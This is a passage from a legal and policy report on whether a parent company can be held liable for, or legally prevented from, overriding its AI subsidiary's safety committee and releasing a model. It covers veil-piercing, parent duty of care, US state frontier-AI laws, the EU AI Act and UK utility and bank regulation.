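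Illinois allows such a negligence claim. Two workers died in a refinery fire in 1995, and their families blamed budget cuts that the refinery's parent had imposed. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA, Inc.* (2007), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent can be liable if it dictates a subsidiary's budget strategy and directs how the subsidiary carries it out, in disregard of the subsidiary's interests. Setting general policies and supervising budgets is usually not enough. Claimants could use the case against a parent that underfunds a safety team, but they would need evidence of specific directions from the parent as well as a smaller budget.

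When deciding whether to pierce the veil, Delaware's Court of Chancery considers whether the subsidiary had enough capital for its business, was solvent and observed corporate formalities, and whether its owner siphoned off its money and used it only as a façade. The owner's use of the company must also itself involve fraud or injustice. An accident that leaves victims unpaid is not enough on its own, because limited liability often leaves creditors unpaid.

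The parent in *Manichaean Capital v. Exela Technologies* (2021) allegedly went further. Former stockholders had won a judgment of about $58 million against its subsidiary, SourceHOV. They alleged that the parent then arranged the group's financing so that money bypassed SourceHOV, and the court let their piercing claim proceed. If P emptied S's accounts shortly before a dangerous release, S's victims could make a similar argument. Their case would be much weaker if S was well funded and P had merely replaced S's board to get the release approved.

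Holding a sister company liable is even harder. Epps Coulson's *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law* explains that claimants typically have to pierce the veil twice, first from the debtor company to its owner and then from the owner to the affiliate. P could therefore keep the income from a model in one subsidiary and the liabilities in another, and victims would have to justify piercing the veil each time.

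### How often claimants succeed

Success rates in American studies of veil-piercing look surprisingly high. Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of roughly 1,600 reported decisions up to 1985. The rate was about 37% when the shareholder was a company and 43% when it was an individual. Peter Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) found a rate of about 49% in 2,908 cases from 1658 to 2006. John Matheson's *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (2009) looked only at parents and subsidiaries, and found a rate of roughly 21% in about 360 decisions, mostly from the 1990s and 2000s.

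Matheson's figure is the most relevant to P, but it doesn't measure the chance that P would have to pay after an accident. Lawyers usually don't bring claims they think are hopeless, and parties who agree about the likely result tend to settle, so the cases that reach a decision are disproportionately the uncertain ones. Suppose 1,000 people have claims against subsidiaries that cannot pay. If 900 never try to reach the parent, 80 settle, and four of the other 20 persuade a judge to pierce the veil, a study of decisions will find a 20% success rate, even though only 0.4% of the original group won a piercing judgment.

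Settlements have the opposite effect, because some of those 80 claimants will have received money from the parent. The studies also mix contract disputes and accidents, and many of the parents in them had mishandled their subsidiary's money or records. For a parent that keeps S well funded and its records in order, a chance of a few per cent seems more realistic than 21%, though nobody has measured it.

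### The parent's own duty of care

Cape avoided the American judgment in 1990, but in 2012 it lost *Chandler v Cape* in the Court of Appeal to a subsidiary's former worker. David Chandler had worked for Cape Building Products around 1960, breathed asbestos dust and developed asbestosis decades later. His employer no longer existed, so he sued Cape for breaching its own duty to advise on a safe system of work or ensure that there was one. The court could therefore hold Cape liable without piercing the corporate veil.

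The court held that a parent may owe such a duty if four conditions are met: the two businesses are the same in the relevant respect; the parent knows, or should know, more about safety in the industry than the subsidiary; it knows, or should know, that the subsidiary's system is unsafe; and it should foresee that the subsidiary or its employees will rely on the parent's knowledge for protection. vLex's *Parent Company Liable For Personal Injury Claim Incurred By Subsidiary* points out that a parent may have this responsibility even if it never formally decided to take it on.

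In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the English parent of a copper mine over polluted water. The UK Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed and treated the four conditions in *Chandler* as examples, not a checklist. There is no special test for parents, so a court considers how far the parent took over, intervened in, controlled, supervised or advised the management of the relevant activity. A parent can also take on a duty by writing a defective safety policy for the group, by making its subsidiaries follow a policy, or by claiming in public that it supervises them.

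In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), more than 40,000 Nigerians blamed Shell's subsidiary for oil spills. The Supreme Court rejected the Court of Appeal's view that issuing group-wide policies could never in itself create a duty of care. In both *Okpabi* and *Vedanta*, the Supreme Court decided only whether the claims could go ahead, not whether the parent was liable. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

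P would struggle to deny involvement if it had overridden S's committee. Suppose P's own researchers read the committee's refusal, declare the tests too cautious and order the release. P has then intervened in the decision that caused the harm, claimed superior knowledge and received a written warning. The committee should send its reasons to P as well as to S, so that P could not easily deny later that it knew of the danger.

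Claimants would still face serious obstacles. Chandler was an employee and the villagers lived near the mine, whereas someone whose bank account is emptied by a criminal using S's model has a much more distant relationship with P. English courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime, and they seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. A claim would be strongest where a model physically injures people in a way that P had been warned about. It would be much weaker after a large cyberattack on companies, though such an attack may be more likely.

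### The incentive to stay uninvolved

P's lawyers might advise it to stay out of S's safety decisions altogether, since a parent that does nothing is harder to sue. Law firms have long given similar advice, for example in Arnold & Porter's *Parent Companies Can Take Steps to Reduce Exposure* (2003). The article also says that claimants may prefer to face a large international company before a jury, because the local subsidiary may be a respected employer.

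A parent can avoid liability by leaving safety to its subsidiary. In *AAA v Unilever* (2018), workers and residents on a Kenyan tea plantation sued Unilever over attacks on them during the violence that followed the 2007 election. The Court of Appeal found no arguable claim against the parent, largely because the Kenyan subsidiary had managed its own security risks. A parent with good safety experts could therefore conclude that it should keep them away from its subsidiary. This perverse incentive is a fair objection to the English rule.

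But a parent that claims in its published policies to supervise its subsidiaries' safety may still be liable if it does nothing, because under *Vedanta* that failure may itself be a breach of responsibility. AI companies publish a lot about their safety frameworks, partly to reassure customers and governments. If P promises on its website that its experts review every frontier model in the group, it can hardly argue in court that it had no responsibility for S's models. P could delete the promise to reduce this risk, but customers and investors might notice.

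The objection is stronger when the parent never made such promises, or when the safety committee sits in the parent. If the OpenAI Foundation's committee approved a model despite a clear warning, claimants could cite its review as evidence that the Foundation shared in managing the release. A cautious parent might therefore prefer not to have a committee. That would usually be a mistake, because the committee may prevent the accident. A legislature could remove this reason to avoid having one by protecting parents that review models carefully and in good faith.

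A parent that overrides the committee becomes involved in the decision. P's best defence would be that its appointees on S's board were acting only for S when they made the decision. Emails from P's management telling the appointees how to vote would badly damage that defence.

### Legislatures that have changed the rule

The California Legislature passed *SB 1047*, which included a veil-piercing rule written for AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would also have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage, according to Acheson, Chou and Epstein's *California Passes Leading AI Safety Bill, Awaits Governor Approval*.

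Under section 22606(c)(2), a court "shall disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable if it found that the companies had purposely and unreasonably taken steps to limit or avoid liability while developing the group's structure, and that the resulting structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction. Joint and several liability would have let the state collect the whole amount from any of the companies. Acheson and colleagues wrote that courts "may" disregard corporate formalities and impose this liability, but the bill required courts to do so, to the maximum extent the law allowed, once both conditions were met.

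The clause would have removed the need to prove fraud, which is the hardest part of the usual American tests. But it would not have made every parent liable. If P had bought S years earlier and left it with enough money, California would have struggled to show that P set up the structure to avoid liability. The clause would have fitted well if P had instead moved the riskiest model into a new company with £1 of capital a week before release. Cases between these two would have depended on how the courts interpreted the word "unreasonably".

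Louisiana has moved in the opposite direction. Its courts could previously treat affiliated companies as one business based on a long list of connections between them. Since August 2024, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 277 (SB 10)* (2024) has barred courts from disregarding a company's separate personality merely because one or more of nine circumstances exist. These include common control, common directors, shared offices, unified administration, and one company's dependence on another for all its business. All nine could easily apply to S and P. Victims can still argue that P used S for fraud, but showing that P makes every important decision will no longer be enough for a court to disregard S's separate personality.

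The Ohio General Assembly's *Sub. S. B. No. 146* (2025), a bill, would limit when the state and its agencies can pierce the veil. Unless an Ohio statute expressly makes the owner liable, a public body would have to prove that the owner controlled the company completely, used that control to commit a fraud or an illegal or similarly unlawful act against that same public body, and thereby caused it a loss. An Ohio regulator trying to make P pay for S's dangerous release would probably fail on the second element, because the release would mainly wrong other people.

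The bill's sponsor, Theresa Gavarone, argued that agencies had pursued individuals for doing their jobs, according to the Ohio Senate's *Senate Passes Gavarone Bill Protecting Workers From Government Overreach*. That may be a good reason to protect employees, but the bill also protects shareholders and affiliates, including parent companies. The first version of the Ohio General Assembly's *S. B. No. 146* (2025) covered claims by anyone, not only by public bodies. The Senate passed a narrower version in October 2025. As of June 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *Senate Bill 146* page did not show that the House had passed it.

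The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) gives victims someone to sue in the EU without piercing the corporate veil. It applies to products, including software such as AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of negligence. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, or a fulfilment company if there is neither.

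If S is English, it is outside the EU, so if an Irish sister company brought S's model to the European market, a person injured in France could sue the sister company as importer. P would not be liable merely because it owned both companies, but it could be liable as a manufacturer if it sold the model under its own name or trademark, as many groups do. It is less clear who imports a model that Europeans use over the internet. The authorised representative may then matter more, but the directive does not require a representative to have enough money to pay damages.

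The directive also covers only claims by individuals for death, injury, property damage, and loss of data they do not use professionally. A hospital could not use it to recover the cost of a cyberattack, but a patient injured as a result might have a claim.

### What an override could cost P

The effect on P's decision depends on the size of the possible harm and the chance that victims can recover damages from P. Suppose that releasing the model against the committee's refusal carries a 2% chance of an accident causing £5 billion of harm, and that S would be liable for all of it but has assets of £300 million. The expected harm is £100 million (2% of £5 billion).

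P stands to lose S's assets, an expected loss of £6 million. P would owe the remaining £4.7 billion only if the victims could hold it liable, so its expected liability for that part is £94 million multiplied by the chance that they could. The table's figures for that chance, 2% for veil-piercing and 15% for the direct duty of care, are guesses about a well-run parent.

| Chance that victims reach P | Expected loss of S's assets | P's expected liability | Total |
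|---|---|---|---|
| None | £6m | £0 | £6m |
| 2%: piercing only | £6m | £1.9m | £7.9m |
| 17%: piercing or direct duty | £6m | £16.0m | £22.0m |
| 21%: Matheson's rate | £6m | £19.7m | £25.7m |
| 100%: P always pays | £6m | £94m | £100m |

If obeying the committee means a 30-day delay at £1 million a day, P saves £30 million by overriding it. Overriding is then profitable for P in every row except the last, even though the expected harm is more than three times the cost of the delay. It becomes unprofitable only when the victims' chance of reaching P exceeds about 26%.

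These figures leave out regulatory fines, legal costs, lost customers and insurance, and P's directors may care about the victims for their own sake. On the other hand, P could reduce its exposure by leaving only £50 million in S, though a Delaware court might treat that as a reason to hold P liable. A large enough catastrophe would cost more than even P could pay, so full liability would still not make P bear the whole cost.

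A legislature could strengthen the deterrent by making parents liable whenever they override a refusal. But P could still decide that the product was worth the risk, and compensation can come very late. Chandler's case ended about half a century after he breathed the dust. A person who expected to be harmed could in theory ask for an injunction beforehand, but would have to persuade a judge that they faced imminent and serious harm. The committee has no claim in negligence because it is not a victim.

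The prospect of liability may deter P from overriding the committee's refusal. But if P orders the release on day 14 anyway, that prospect does not invalidate the order or give S's engineers a legal reason to refuse it.

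## Finding out which company AI law binds

A parent company cannot override a statute that forbids its subsidiary to release a model without a safety sign-off, but the main AI laws in the United States and the EU don't impose such a ban. They mostly require a developer to write a safety procedure and follow it. Whether a sign-off is a legal duty therefore depends on what the developer has written into its procedure, which company in the group has to follow it, and whether the parent can have it rewritten.

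### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that "together with its affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

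The parent, P, is an affiliate of its subsidiary, S, because it controls S. If S had $40 million in revenue last year and P's other businesses had $20 billion, S is a large frontier developer and must follow stricter rules. The Act counts affiliates only when calculating revenue, so S, not P, has to publish the safety framework, report incidents and pay any penalties.

New York adopted almost the same scheme. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment introduced California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315.

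These laws can apply to an English company. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. Morrison Foerster say more cautiously that California's Act "may" apply outside the state because it does not expressly limit its geographical scope. S should assume it is covered if Californians can use its model.

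P might be a developer too. The definition includes a person who "initiated the training" of a model, which could describe a parent that ordered a training run and supplied the computers. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) also counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as a "person", and Illinois uses the same words, so an attorney general could argue that S and P trained the model together as one person. A court would probably want more evidence than common ownership, because the legislature would not have needed to add the affiliates' revenue separately if every corporate group were one person. The attorney general's argument would be strongest if P's engineers ran the training in P's data centre.

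It would be harder to hold P responsible if P only released what S had trained. All three laws define deployment as making a model available to a "third party", and none of them specifies whether a parent is one. S could give P the weights, let P publish them, and claim that S itself had deployed nothing. A court might well reject that claim and treat S as having deployed the model through P, but the penalty would still fall on S.

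Illinois nearly addressed part of this problem. Under a draft of its bill, a model's original developer was not responsible as its developer when an "unaffiliated person" modified the model. This implied that the original developer might remain responsible when an affiliate modified it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed deleting that rule, and the bill the Senate passed omits it.

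### Ownership filings and audits

From January 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it, along with certain former owners. If the parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. P owns all of S's ordinary shares, so S would have to list P in either case.

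The filing could help a regulator notice a reorganisation, because the developer must renew it whenever ownership of the model is transferred. But nobody has to disclose whether the owner can overrule a safety committee. The section also does not specify whether an "interest" means voting power or a financial stake. Grok's developer would presumably have to name SpaceX as an owner. If Musk had most of the votes but less than half the stock, whether the developer had to name him too could depend on which meaning applies. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

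Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The annual audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor must assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for compliance, which Latham & Watkins interprets as checking whether they have enough authority and resources (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

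An auditor who takes that seriously should ask whether P can overrule or dismiss S's safety lead. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, so investors and regulators could read the answer. But the audit concerns S's compliance with the Act, and a parent's power to overrule S does not by itself breach it.

The independence rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other but does not mention the developer's affiliates. An auditor partly owned by P might therefore qualify, so S should exclude such auditors in its own rules.

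### How a published promise becomes a legal duty

All three states require a large developer to describe in its framework how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe the internal governance that puts this into practice. None of the laws requires a safety committee or gives anyone a veto. A framework under which the chief executive reads the test results and decides would probably comply.

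But the developer must comply with whatever framework it publishes. Suppose S's framework provides that "S will not release a frontier model unless the Safety Committee has approved the release in writing." If S then releases a model that the committee refused to approve, S breaks the law in each state whose AI law covers it. The wording has to create an obligation. If the framework provides only that the committee "may review" a release, S can comply without consulting the committee.

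S's directors could then refuse P's order on the ground that the release would be illegal. An English court might give less weight to a breach of Californian law than to a breach of English law, and the UK has no comparable statute. S could reduce that doubt by putting the same sign-off in its articles.

Enforcement is slow, and the penalties are small for a large corporate group. In California, only the attorney general can recover the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and neither gives private individuals a right to sue.

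SB 53 contains no specific power to stop a release. The attorney general could perhaps ask for an order under California's unfair competition law, which he has used against OpenAI, but he would first have to learn that S was about to ignore its committee. The Act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to him, and a court can grant them an urgent injunction against retaliation. That might keep S's safety lead in the job without stopping the release.

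### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has published two safety frameworks, and the law may enforce only the weaker one. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before SB 53 became law. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

Not For Private Gain describes the newer framework as a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and lists several commitments it omits. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should stop developing a model once it reaches critical capability in certain fields, and should work with outside testers. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The newer framework states only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

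If OpenAI released a model without consulting the Safety Advisory Group, it would breach the Preparedness Framework, but it might not breach SB 53 if the newer document doesn't require this consultation. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI's leadership reject the group's recommendations, so an attorney general who enforced the whole framework could make OpenAI consult the group but couldn't make it follow the group's advice.

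California could argue that both documents are binding. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI would reply that SB 53 requires one framework and that the company wrote the newer document to meet that requirement. OpenAI probably has the better argument, since companies would write fewer safety documents if each one became legally binding.

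The older document still has some legal significance. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI told the public it had followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew it had not, it could be liable for the same $1 million penalty. Not For Private Gain reports that some critics have also claimed OpenAI broke California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The newer framework appeared three months later, so the claim presumably rests on the older one.

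The Preparedness Framework set no safeguards for models with critical capabilities, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then designated Astra as critical in cybersecurity without first updating the framework. An attorney general can't enforce an approval step that the developer hasn't written. The framework also didn't mention that the OpenAI Foundation's committee can halt a release, so California would have to rely on its memorandum with the Foundation to defend that power.

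OpenAI had an understandable reason to promise less in the newer document, because breaking a promise in it can lead to a penalty. Other developers have the same incentive, so a legislature that wants binding sign-offs should require them by statute and not depend on developers to volunteer them.

### Having the framework rewritten

P can avoid making S break its framework by having S change the framework first. Under the state laws, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval or have to give advance notice. P could have S remove the requirement for the committee's approval on day 1, release the model on day 14 and publish the change on day 31.

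S would find it hard to hide the change for that long. By the time it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework. If S claimed to have the committee's approval, the report would be false. If it described the new procedure accurately, readers would learn that the approval step had been removed, but the model would already be out.

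The committee shouldn't rely on the argument that S must follow the published version until it publishes another. An attorney general could make this argument because the Act requires the developer to publish a framework and comply with it, which suggests that the framework it follows should be the one it published. But the 30-day allowance would make little sense if a change had no effect before publication.

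S can make it unlawful to skip the committee when changing the framework. The state laws require a framework to describe how the developer updates it, so S could include this rule:

> No change to the Safety Committee's approval right, or to this rule, takes effect until the Committee has consented in writing and S has published the change for 30 days.

If P then had S delete the approval right overnight, S would fail to comply with its own framework. P might still accept the penalty, but the model clause in S's articles also requires the committee's consent before S changes the safety framework. So H could ask an English court for an injunction within days, without waiting for an American attorney general to act.

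### The provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which Article 3 defines as the person or organization that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The provider can be outside the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

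If a subsidiary develops a model and sells it in Europe as its own, the subsidiary is the provider. If the parent commissions the model from the subsidiary and sells it under the parent's brand, the parent is the provider and European law binds it directly, even if none of its own staff worked on the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give examples involving separate businesses and consortia, but contain no specific rule for a parent and its subsidiary. The group should therefore record in writing which company is the provider before it releases a model, and a regulator should ask to see that record.

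Because S is outside the EU, Article 54 requires it to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The representative checks that S has prepared the required documents and met its duties, and answers the Commission's questions. If it has reason to think that S is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and tell the Commission's AI Office why. This could give the AI Office a useful warning, but the Act does not require the representative to be independent of P, and an Irish sister company would be reluctant to report its own group. S should appoint an outsider and give it the committee's refusals.

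Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine depends on whether "its" turnover includes the parent's. If only S's turnover of €400 million counts, 3% is €12 million, so the maximum is €15 million. If the group's turnover of €40 billion counts, the maximum is €1.2 billion. EU competition law often counts the whole group's turnover because it fines an "undertaking", not a single company. Article 101 of the AI Act refers to providers instead, so P would have a reasonable argument that only S's turnover counts.

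The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider mitigate a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply. This is closer to a power to stop a release than anything in the three American laws. But the Commission would have to learn of the danger and gather evidence first, so it is unlikely to act within P's 14 days.

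### What the Code of Practice asks of boards

Providers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. Providers that follow its safety chapter may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing those risks to the management body in its supervisory role, or to another suitable independent body, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

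S's committee could be that body, but the Code does not give it a veto or define "independent" as independent of a parent company. A committee appointed by a board that P controls could therefore arguably satisfy the Code. If a signatory includes a real sign-off in the framework it sends to the AI Office, the Commission can at least compare what the company did with what it promised. Ignoring the sign-off would not automatically breach the AI Act, but it could count against the provider in an investigation into whether it had mitigated the risk.

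The Commission's public list of signatories does not always make clear which company made the promise. It lists Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, but does not list Google DeepMind separately. It also lists OpenAI, which could mean either the Foundation or Group. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Whether xAI's signature covers SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC depends partly on whether the LLC is the original signatory under another name.

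### Regulating companies instead of models

Some of these difficulties arise because legislators start with the model and then look for its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose starting with the company. They would apply frontier rules to any person or entity that spends more than a set amount, such as $1 billion a year, on developing advanced general-purpose AI.

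They argue that the amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a worse measure of how dangerous it is. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used too little computing to meet the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. They also argue that some risks do not come from a model's properties. For example, a company might fail to guard a dangerous algorithm, or it might secretly abolish an internal governance mechanism. Abolishing the mechanism is close to what P wants to do at S.

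A spending test could also cover P. If P buys the computers and pays the researchers, P has spent the money, even though S formally trains the model. But if P gives S cash and S spends it, only S would meet the test. A group could put $600 million of research into each of two subsidiaries, so that neither reached $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this kind of evasion. They reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies together, using tools such as veil-piercing and tests of common control, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with five to ten frontier developers in the United States. This is a good answer to which companies count towards the threshold, but it leaves open which companies must obey. A regulator could add up both subsidiaries' spending and still have no power to give their parent an order.

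Their sample definition does not mention affiliates, although they suggest elsewhere that the law could cover "related entities acting in concert". A statute based on their proposal should impose the duty on the parent as well as the subsidiary. They also mention, without endorsing it, a requirement to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. That would achieve little if the parent could replace the subsidiary's board the same day.

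### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

As with the Code, names such as Google and xAI do not show which company in the group made the promise. The accord probably doesn't replace the state laws either. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document designated by the state. But under the bill the Senate passed, that document must require independent audits, so a voluntary promise to have one would be unlikely to qualify.

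### What the laws mean for S and P

The table assumes that S trains the model in England, sells it under its own name, and has users in all three states and the EU. P is abroad and has not taken part in the training.

| Law | Who has the duty? | How does P count? | Does the law require a sign-off? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | S | Its revenue can make S "large" | Only if S's framework does | $1 million per violation |
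| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | S | Its revenue counts, and S must disclose its ownership | Only if S's framework does | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audit from 2028 | S | Its revenue counts, and S must disclose its ownership | Only if S's framework does; an auditor checks compliance | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | S, as provider | Its turnover may increase the fine | No, but S must assess and mitigate systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

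If P orders the release on day 14, S should first check its published framework. If the framework requires the committee's approval, S's directors can refuse on the ground that the release would break Californian law, and the safety lead can report the plan to the attorney general. If the framework only mentions the committee's advice, neither the directors nor the safety lead can rely on the missing approval.

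The penalties may not change P's decision. Once all three state laws are fully in force, a first violation in each state would cost S at most $3 million, compared with the £30 million that P saved by avoiding a delay in the earlier example. Several violations would cost more, but S would owe the money, and P could decide to cover it as a business expense. The European fine could be many times the saving, but only if the Commission can prove a breach of the AI Act and include P's turnover when calculating the fine.

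## Binding a parent outside the regulator's reach

AI laws put most of their duties on S, so a regulator needs other ways to restrain P. Regulators of water companies, banks, nuclear sites and defence contractors have dealt with distant owners for decades. No law yet applies their methods to decisions about training or releasing an AI model, so using them here is only a proposal.

### The promise behind a water licence

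Thames Water's owners include foreign pension funds and investment companies. Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, regulates the company through its licence, the *Thames Water Consolidated Appointment* (Ofwat, 2024). The licence requires Thames Water to have, at all times, a legally enforceable promise (an "undertaking") from its "ultimate controller", and another from its top UK holding company if that is a different entity. The owner promises to give the company the information it needs to comply with the licence, to do nothing that may cause a breach, and to make its other subsidiaries do the same.

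Smaller water companies need a broader promise from their owners, who must keep a minimum number of independent directors on the board and supply resources. Ofwat's *Consultation under section 12A of the Water Industry Act 1991* (2023) proposed that the owner of ESP Water should have to provide staff, assets and money as soon as the company demanded them in writing. The existing clause covered only money, and only as much as Ofwat decided was necessary. The newer wording would suit S, which could then demand computing power for safety tests without first persuading a regulator.

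Ofwat defines a controller broadly, as anyone in a position to "materially influence" the company's policy. As Campbell explained in *Letter to Rt Hon Liam Byrne MP* (2025), the right to appoint one director or to veto decisions can be enough, even if the holder never uses it. In 2007 Ofwat treated the investment group Macquarie as a controller because of the reserved rights attached to its shares. The same definition would cover a founder who dominates P. It would also cover H, the independent holder of S's special share, but H could safely sign because H would only be promising not to make S break the rules.

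The undertaking is weak because the owner gives it to the water company, not to Ofwat. Ofwat acknowledged in *Thames Water* (2018) that it could not pursue an owner who broke the promise. It observed that fining the company instead "invites a calculation" by the owner about whether a breach would be profitable. It also described the undertaking as only as good as the company's willingness to enforce it. S's directors would be reluctant to sue the parent that appoints them.

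Ofwat therefore added a licence condition that requires Thames Water to enforce the undertaking if Ofwat directs it to. If the company refuses, it breaches its licence. According to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the industry for the government in 2025, a breach normally obliges Ofwat to issue an enforcement order and allows it to impose fines. But if Thames Water sues its owner and loses, it has done what Ofwat asked and has not breached the condition.

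While an owner's breach continues, Thames Water also needs Ofwat's approval for any new contract with that owner or the owner's other subsidiaries. A similar rule would be awkward for an AI group whose companies share engineers and data centres. Thames Water worried that enforcing an undertaking might conflict with its directors' duty to promote the company's success. Ofwat replied that a regulated company cannot succeed without its licence. S's directors could give P the same answer if S needed a licence to operate.

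By September 2025 Thames Water had not reported to Ofwat any breach of an undertaking, although it was in severe financial trouble. This is only weak evidence that the undertakings work, because the company itself has to report any breach, and an owner can leave a company heavily in debt without breaking a promise about information and licence breaches.

Some of the licence's best protections don't depend on the owner. Thames Water must keep enough rights and resources, apart from money, for a court-appointed special administrator to take over and run the business. It needs Ofwat's consent to transfer those assets to an affiliate. If its credit rating falls too far, most payments to affiliates also need Ofwat's approval. An AI regulator could similarly require S to keep its weights, training code and security staff where an independent manager could take charge of them.

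The Commission wanted to go further. According to the law firm Freshfields, it recommended letting the regulator direct parents and ultimate controllers to stop them from undermining a water company's resilience. It also proposed a power to require financial support from parents, an idea that the Institute for Government traces to financial regulation. Freshfields noted that the government's White Paper of January 2026 did not mention a related recommendation, a power to block changes of controller. The government had still not introduced its Water Bill when the EFRA Committee's *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026) appeared on 4 November.

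### Direct orders to the parent of a bank

British financial regulators can bind a parent company without its consent. The *Financial Services Act 2012* gave them powers over unregulated parents by adding Part 12A to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, according to the *Financial Services Act 2012 Explanatory Notes*. Section 192C lets a regulator order such a parent to do something or refrain from it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may act if it considers an order desirable to advance one of its operational objectives, according to the FCA's *REC 4.6A The section 192C power to direct qualifying parent undertakings*. A parent that disobeys risks public censure and a fine with no fixed maximum, and the regulator can also fine anyone knowingly involved. The parent can challenge the order before a tribunal.

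With that power, an AI regulator could order P not to vote to delete the model clause or replace S's board. P would still keep its shares and profits.

Section 192B, in *Powers exercisable in relation to parent undertakings*, limits the power to parents incorporated in the UK or with a place of business there. It could therefore cover an American parent with a London office, but not one with no UK presence. The parent must also be a financial institution of a kind the Treasury has listed, so an AI version of the law would need a different list.

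Banking regulators elsewhere address the territorial problem by requiring foreign groups to have a local holding company. Since 2016 the US Federal Reserve has required foreign banks with at least $50 billion of assets in American subsidiaries to hold those subsidiaries through a single American company. The EU has a similar rule for large foreign groups with more than one EU bank or investment firm. The main purpose is to keep capital in the country, but the rules also give the regulator a local parent company that it can command.

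Requiring P to hold its shares in S through an English company, P-UK, could work well for S. Only P-UK could then vote on S's directors and articles, and the regulator could order it not to use those votes to get round a refusal. P could replace P-UK's directors within a day, but the new directors would be under the same order. P-UK would need the regulator's consent to transfer the shares, because otherwise P could take them back.

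### The nuclear operator that must control its own site

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, concentrates on the subsidiary. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, only a corporate body can hold a nuclear site licence, and it cannot transfer the licence. The ONR expects the licensee itself to control activities on the site and to employ enough experts to understand the hazards. When the licensee buys work from its parent or a contractor, it must be an "intelligent customer", meaning it knows what it needs and can judge whether the work is good enough.

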